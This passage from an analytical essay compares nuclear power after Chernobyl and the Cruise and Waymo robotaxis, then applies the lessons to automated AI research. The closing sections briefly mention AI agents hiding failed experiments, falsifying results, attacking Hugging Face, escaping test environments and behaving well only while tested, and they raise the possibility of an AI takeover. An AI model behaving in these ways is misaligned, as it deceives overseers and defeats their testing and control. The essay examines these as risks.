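The disagreement is partly about what to count. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows that American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, but the growth came from plants approved before 1977. Reactors often took around a decade to build, so a collapse in orders in the mid-1970s would show up as a collapse in openings in the mid-1980s, around the time of Chernobyl. Anyone who counts operating plants could therefore blame the accident for part of a decline that began much earlier. The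 decline's concentration in democracies doesn't settle the matter, because democracies also had the most orders to cancel.

Cost is the main rival explanation. Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* puts American nuclear construction costs, before interest and adjusted for inflation, at $1–2 per watt in the early 1970s and $4–10 by the late 1980s. The recent Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $15 per watt. Safety rules explain part of the increase. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators adding requirements during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. But MIT News reports that an MIT team studied 50 years of American construction and found that safety rules were only one of many causes. To the team's surprise, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one.

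China built reactors more cheaply over time, and its nuclear output has grown almost ninefold in two decades. So nuclear power can still grow after Chernobyl, at least where voters and lobbyists have less power to stop a plant. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. An accident can therefore give an industry's competitors a political opportunity, even if it happened in another country and to a different type of reactor.

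Losing trust in nuclear power didn't necessarily make people safer, either. Makarin and colleagues find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement instead of replacing them, and that such reactors are more likely to have accidents. They also estimate that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead has shortened people's lives by a total of 318 million years, though they warn against taking the figure literally and can't say how many meltdowns the unbuilt plants might have caused. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, expected the radiation to eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it.

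The nuclear case gives some support to the idea that a technology needs trust to grow, but less than the popular story suggests. The industry was already in trouble, and some of the added cost came from the effort to make nuclear power safe.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars offer a closer comparison, since two companies ran similar services in the same city under the same regulators. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it found Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, later admitted to filing a false report about the crash, and lost General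 Motors' funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, kept its permits. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says they had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. It puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

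The data come from the company, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are harder to compare precisely than injuries because, at the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 3.4 deaths over the same distance.

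The contrast between Waymo and Cruise supports the claim that trust permits growth, but other factors could also explain their different outcomes. Waymo had been working on the technology for longer, and General Motors also cited the cost of building the business and the growing competition. The case shows quite well that permission to operate depended on more than the crash itself. A human driver caused the first impact, and the dragging alone might have led to a recall and a software fix. Cruise made its return much harder by misleading the regulator. An AI agent that hides a failed experiment creates a similar problem for a laboratory, which can no longer rely on the agent's other reports.

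### What carries over to AI research

These cases support one link in the main reply to premise 3, that people let a technology do more when they trust it. They also suggest that this link often works like a switch, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, rather than like the smooth trust factor in the two-stock model. The MAX lost all its flights for 20 months, and Cruise lost all its driverless miles. A small safety gain may therefore do nothing for growth until it prevents or ends a ban.

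The link is strongest where the people in danger can refuse the risk. Passengers can avoid an airline, and a regulator can ground its aircraft. Automated AI research happens inside a company that uses the research itself and mostly decides for itself whether to proceed, while some of the danger falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This makes it more like a freight railway in 1890 than a modern airline. The railways bought steel rails because the rails saved money, but left most freight cars without air brakes until Congress acted. Laboratories have the same reason to put everyday alignment ahead of protection against rare disasters.

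Safety can be essential to a company's growth without much affecting the growth of its field. When regulators stopped the Comet and Cruise, rivals took their customers and the technologies kept growing. A laboratory that halts research after an incident may likewise lose its lead to rivals. But Chernobyl seems to have hurt reactor builders that had nothing to do with it, so a severe enough AI accident could slow every laboratory at once.

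For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed experts about how the aviation industry was adopting AI. He found little sign of companies cutting corners to get ahead, and some evidence of a long, slow "race to the top". But aviation already had strict certification and decades of experience with automation, and AI laboratories have neither for their own research. Hunt's findings are therefore better evidence of what strong institutions can achieve than of how AI companies will behave without them.

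The historical cases can't show whether safety gains compound in research. A safer jet carries more passengers, but it doesn't design the next jet or help its designers work faster. In the two-stock model, the cases are evidence about γ, the effect of trust, but not about *a* or *b*. They also can't show whether an alignment gain speeds up research more or less than a capability gain that takes the same resources.

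Of these technologies, driverless cars come closest to a feedback loop. A good safety record brings permission to drive more miles, and engineers can use recordings of rare situations from those miles to improve the next version. When Cruise lost its permits, it also lost this source of data. But engineers still design the cars. When a laboratory trusts an AI system with more research, the extra work is research on the next system, so any effect of trust, including misplaced trust, could feed back more directly than it did in transport.

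The older industries also learned from failures they survived. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents involving large commercial jets since 1959, which killed more than 30,000 people on board. Each left wreckage to examine, and no single accident threatened the industry's existence, let alone humanity's. Soviet officials waited 36 hours to tell local residents about the Chernobyl accident, but they couldn't hide it for long because Swedish monitors soon picked up the radiation. A laboratory can learn in this way from an agent that falsifies a result or breaks out of its test environment, but it can't count on learning from an AI takeover.

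The time it takes to learn from a failure is also a problem. The Comet took more than four years to return to passenger service, and the MAX took 20 months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a rival that kept working would make its algorithms about six times as efficient in 20 months. By the time investigators fully understood a failure, other companies might be using systems to which the lesson no longer applied.

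Investigators of older technologies could also trust their tests more than AI researchers can. The Comet airliner's fuselage split in a water tank because of metal fatigue, which also caused it to split in the air. An AI system, however, may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends.
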